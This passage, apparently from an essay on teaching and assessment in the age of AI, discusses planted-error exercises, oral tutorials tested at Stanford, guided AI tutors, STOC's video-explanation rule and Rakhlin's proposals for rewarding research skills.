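For the last stage, the instructor could also hand out a program with a planted error, such as using the heat capacity of the atmosphere, about 1.0 × 10⁷ joules, instead of the ocean's. The program still ends at 3.1°C, so a student who checks only the final temperature will miss the error. But it warms the Earth by 3.0°C in the first year instead of about 0.5°C. Students who worked out the 5.4 years by hand can compare the program's warming with that figure. The error is realistic, since the climate emulator ACE also warmed far too quickly.

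This sequence combines ideas from several trials, but its value as a whole is untested. It also depends on supervision during stage 3, which takes staff time.

### Changing what earns marks

With every approach so far, students can still use AI to earn homework marks. The simplest response is to base the grade on supervised exams, which the 19-university trial used to measure learning. These are fairly cheap, and staff can mark them without knowing whose they are. But a two-hour exam on paper cannot test whether a student can carry out a long data analysis, and students who have copied all term find out how little they have learned too late to catch up.

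Kestin would let students use AI in exams "like their calculator", since that is how they will work later. Such an exam could test whether students can direct an AI well, but teachers would need a second exam without AI to measure what students can do alone.

In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) tested oral explanation at Stanford, using a format borrowed from Oxford and Cambridge. In spring 2026, they randomly assigned students in an introductory probability course to one of two versions with the same lectures, exams and weekly problem sets. In the usual version, staff graded the homework and offered optional weekly sections. In the other, students met in groups of four for 50 minutes each week, and each student solved a problem at the board without notes.

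The problems at the board were new variants of the homework. In one homework problem, students had to find the chance of a flush in poker, meaning at least five cards of one suit out of seven. In the variant, they had to find the chance that two bridge partners hold at least ten cards of one suit between them. Students could solve the variant by adapting the first solution, but would probably get stuck if they had copied that solution without understanding it.

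Students in the tutorials averaged 72.7 percent on the midterm and 59.5 percent on the final, compared with 58.4 and 50.0 percent for the other students. These are large differences for a change in how a course handles homework. However, the results cover 66 students in one course, and the tutorial group may have had more teaching because the other students could skip their sections. Duchi and colleagues suspect that AI had weakened ordinary homework, but they could not test this because both groups had access to AI.

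The main cost is staff. A course of 300 students in groups of four needs 75 tutorials a week, which would take 19 teaching assistants at Stanford's load of four tutorials each. The tutorials replace some grading and office hours, and Stanford has hired undergraduates who did well in the course. Duchi and colleagues estimate that a university can run the tutorials only if it has fewer than four students for each weekly hour of assistants' time. Stanford has 1.5 to 2, while the large public universities they looked at have 3 to 4, so those universities have little or no assistant time to spare.

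A less time-consuming option is to ask students a few questions about work they have already submitted. Spending five minutes with each student in a class of 80 takes almost seven hours per assignment, but an instructor who picks a quarter of the class at random needs less than two. Students who don't know whether they will be picked still have a reason to understand what they hand in.

Oral assessment can also be unfair. An examiner can see and hear the student, so marking cannot be anonymous. Anxious students and those speaking a second language may do worse than their understanding deserves, and examiners differ in how much they prompt. The Stanford course reduced these risks by giving tutors a common set of questions and letting classmates help anyone who got stuck. Tutors gave 0, 1 or 2 points for preparation and effort and left correctness to the written exams. Tutors can be biased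 in judging effort too, but less depends on their marks than on an oral final exam.

### Students who leave the guided tutor

A student who is tired of hints can open an unrestricted chatbot in another tab. Supervision made this difficult in the Harvard trial, but no university can supervise all homework. The Tennessee trial shows that students may also ignore a tutor. Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way."

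The students who use AI most may also be the ones it harms most. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which a randomly chosen group of students got access to two AI interfaces before the rest. Those students earned higher homework marks but did no better on the next exam. Later, when everyone could choose whether to use the AI, students with less confidence in their own ability used it more. Heavier users of its open-ended chatbot scored lower on the exam, though they may already have been struggling.

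A guided tutor can be useful even though, as the objection says, it cannot force anyone to think. Students in the 19-university trial could presumably open ChatGPT whenever they liked for a whole term, and their exam scores still rose. Access to an unrestricted chatbot does not always lead to copying either. In the Middlebury experiment, 61 percent of those who used AI worked with it mainly as a tutor, and only 9 percent mainly had it do the work, according to chat logs described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Those students had been told that their pay depended on how well they did, and they knew that a test was coming.

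Incentives are probably a better defence than restrictions. The Stanford tutorials did not depend on blocking chatbots. A student could have used one for the whole problem set, but would then have had to solve a variant at the board a few days later. Students are more likely to keep using a guided tutor in a course like that, because hints prepare them for the board better than a finished answer does.

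### Research training and academic credit

Li and colleagues point out that universities generally leave such decisions to individual instructors. Harvard has supplied AI tools without requiring their use. Its technology department introduced two assistants in the summer of 2025, and its business school has a custom tutor for an accounting course. Instructors can redesign a course this way, but doctoral students spend most of their time on research, where a published paper has long been the proof of skill.

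STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors submitting to its 2027 meeting to explain their papers on video. The organisers adopted the rule because AI has made it easier to write papers without understanding them. The videos add little work for reviewers, who can skip them when they have no doubts. But a video is easier to fake than a tutorial, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be a better test, though they would take far more time. Either format would put authors who are less fluent in English at a disadvantage.

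Alexander Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, raised the wider problem with departments in an essay in autumn 2026. He says in *3 Questions*, an interview with Koperniak (2026), that a polished paper is becoming a weaker sign of individual expertise, and he asks departments to reconsider what they reward. He suggests more credit for good questions, replication, shared datasets and informative negative results. When AI did much of the work, he wants evaluators to establish what the researcher contributed and takes responsibility for. He also wants departments to tell doctoral students now what will be expected of them.

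Rakhlin considers training the harder problem. Students have long built intuition through routine calculations, coding and failed attempts, so departments need to distinguish work that builds expertise from work that merely takes time. In climate science, calculating a first heat budget probably builds expertise and reformatting data files probably doesn't, but much of a doctorate lies in between. A student who spends a month debugging an ocean model may learn how the ocean works or only how the code is organised.

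He also warns departments against defining valuable work as whatever AI cannot yet do. AI may eventually be able to exercise judgement and formulate problems, and he advises universities to prepare for systems that are smarter than people in most intellectual work. A department that follows this advice has to decide which abilities its graduates should have even if AI has them too.
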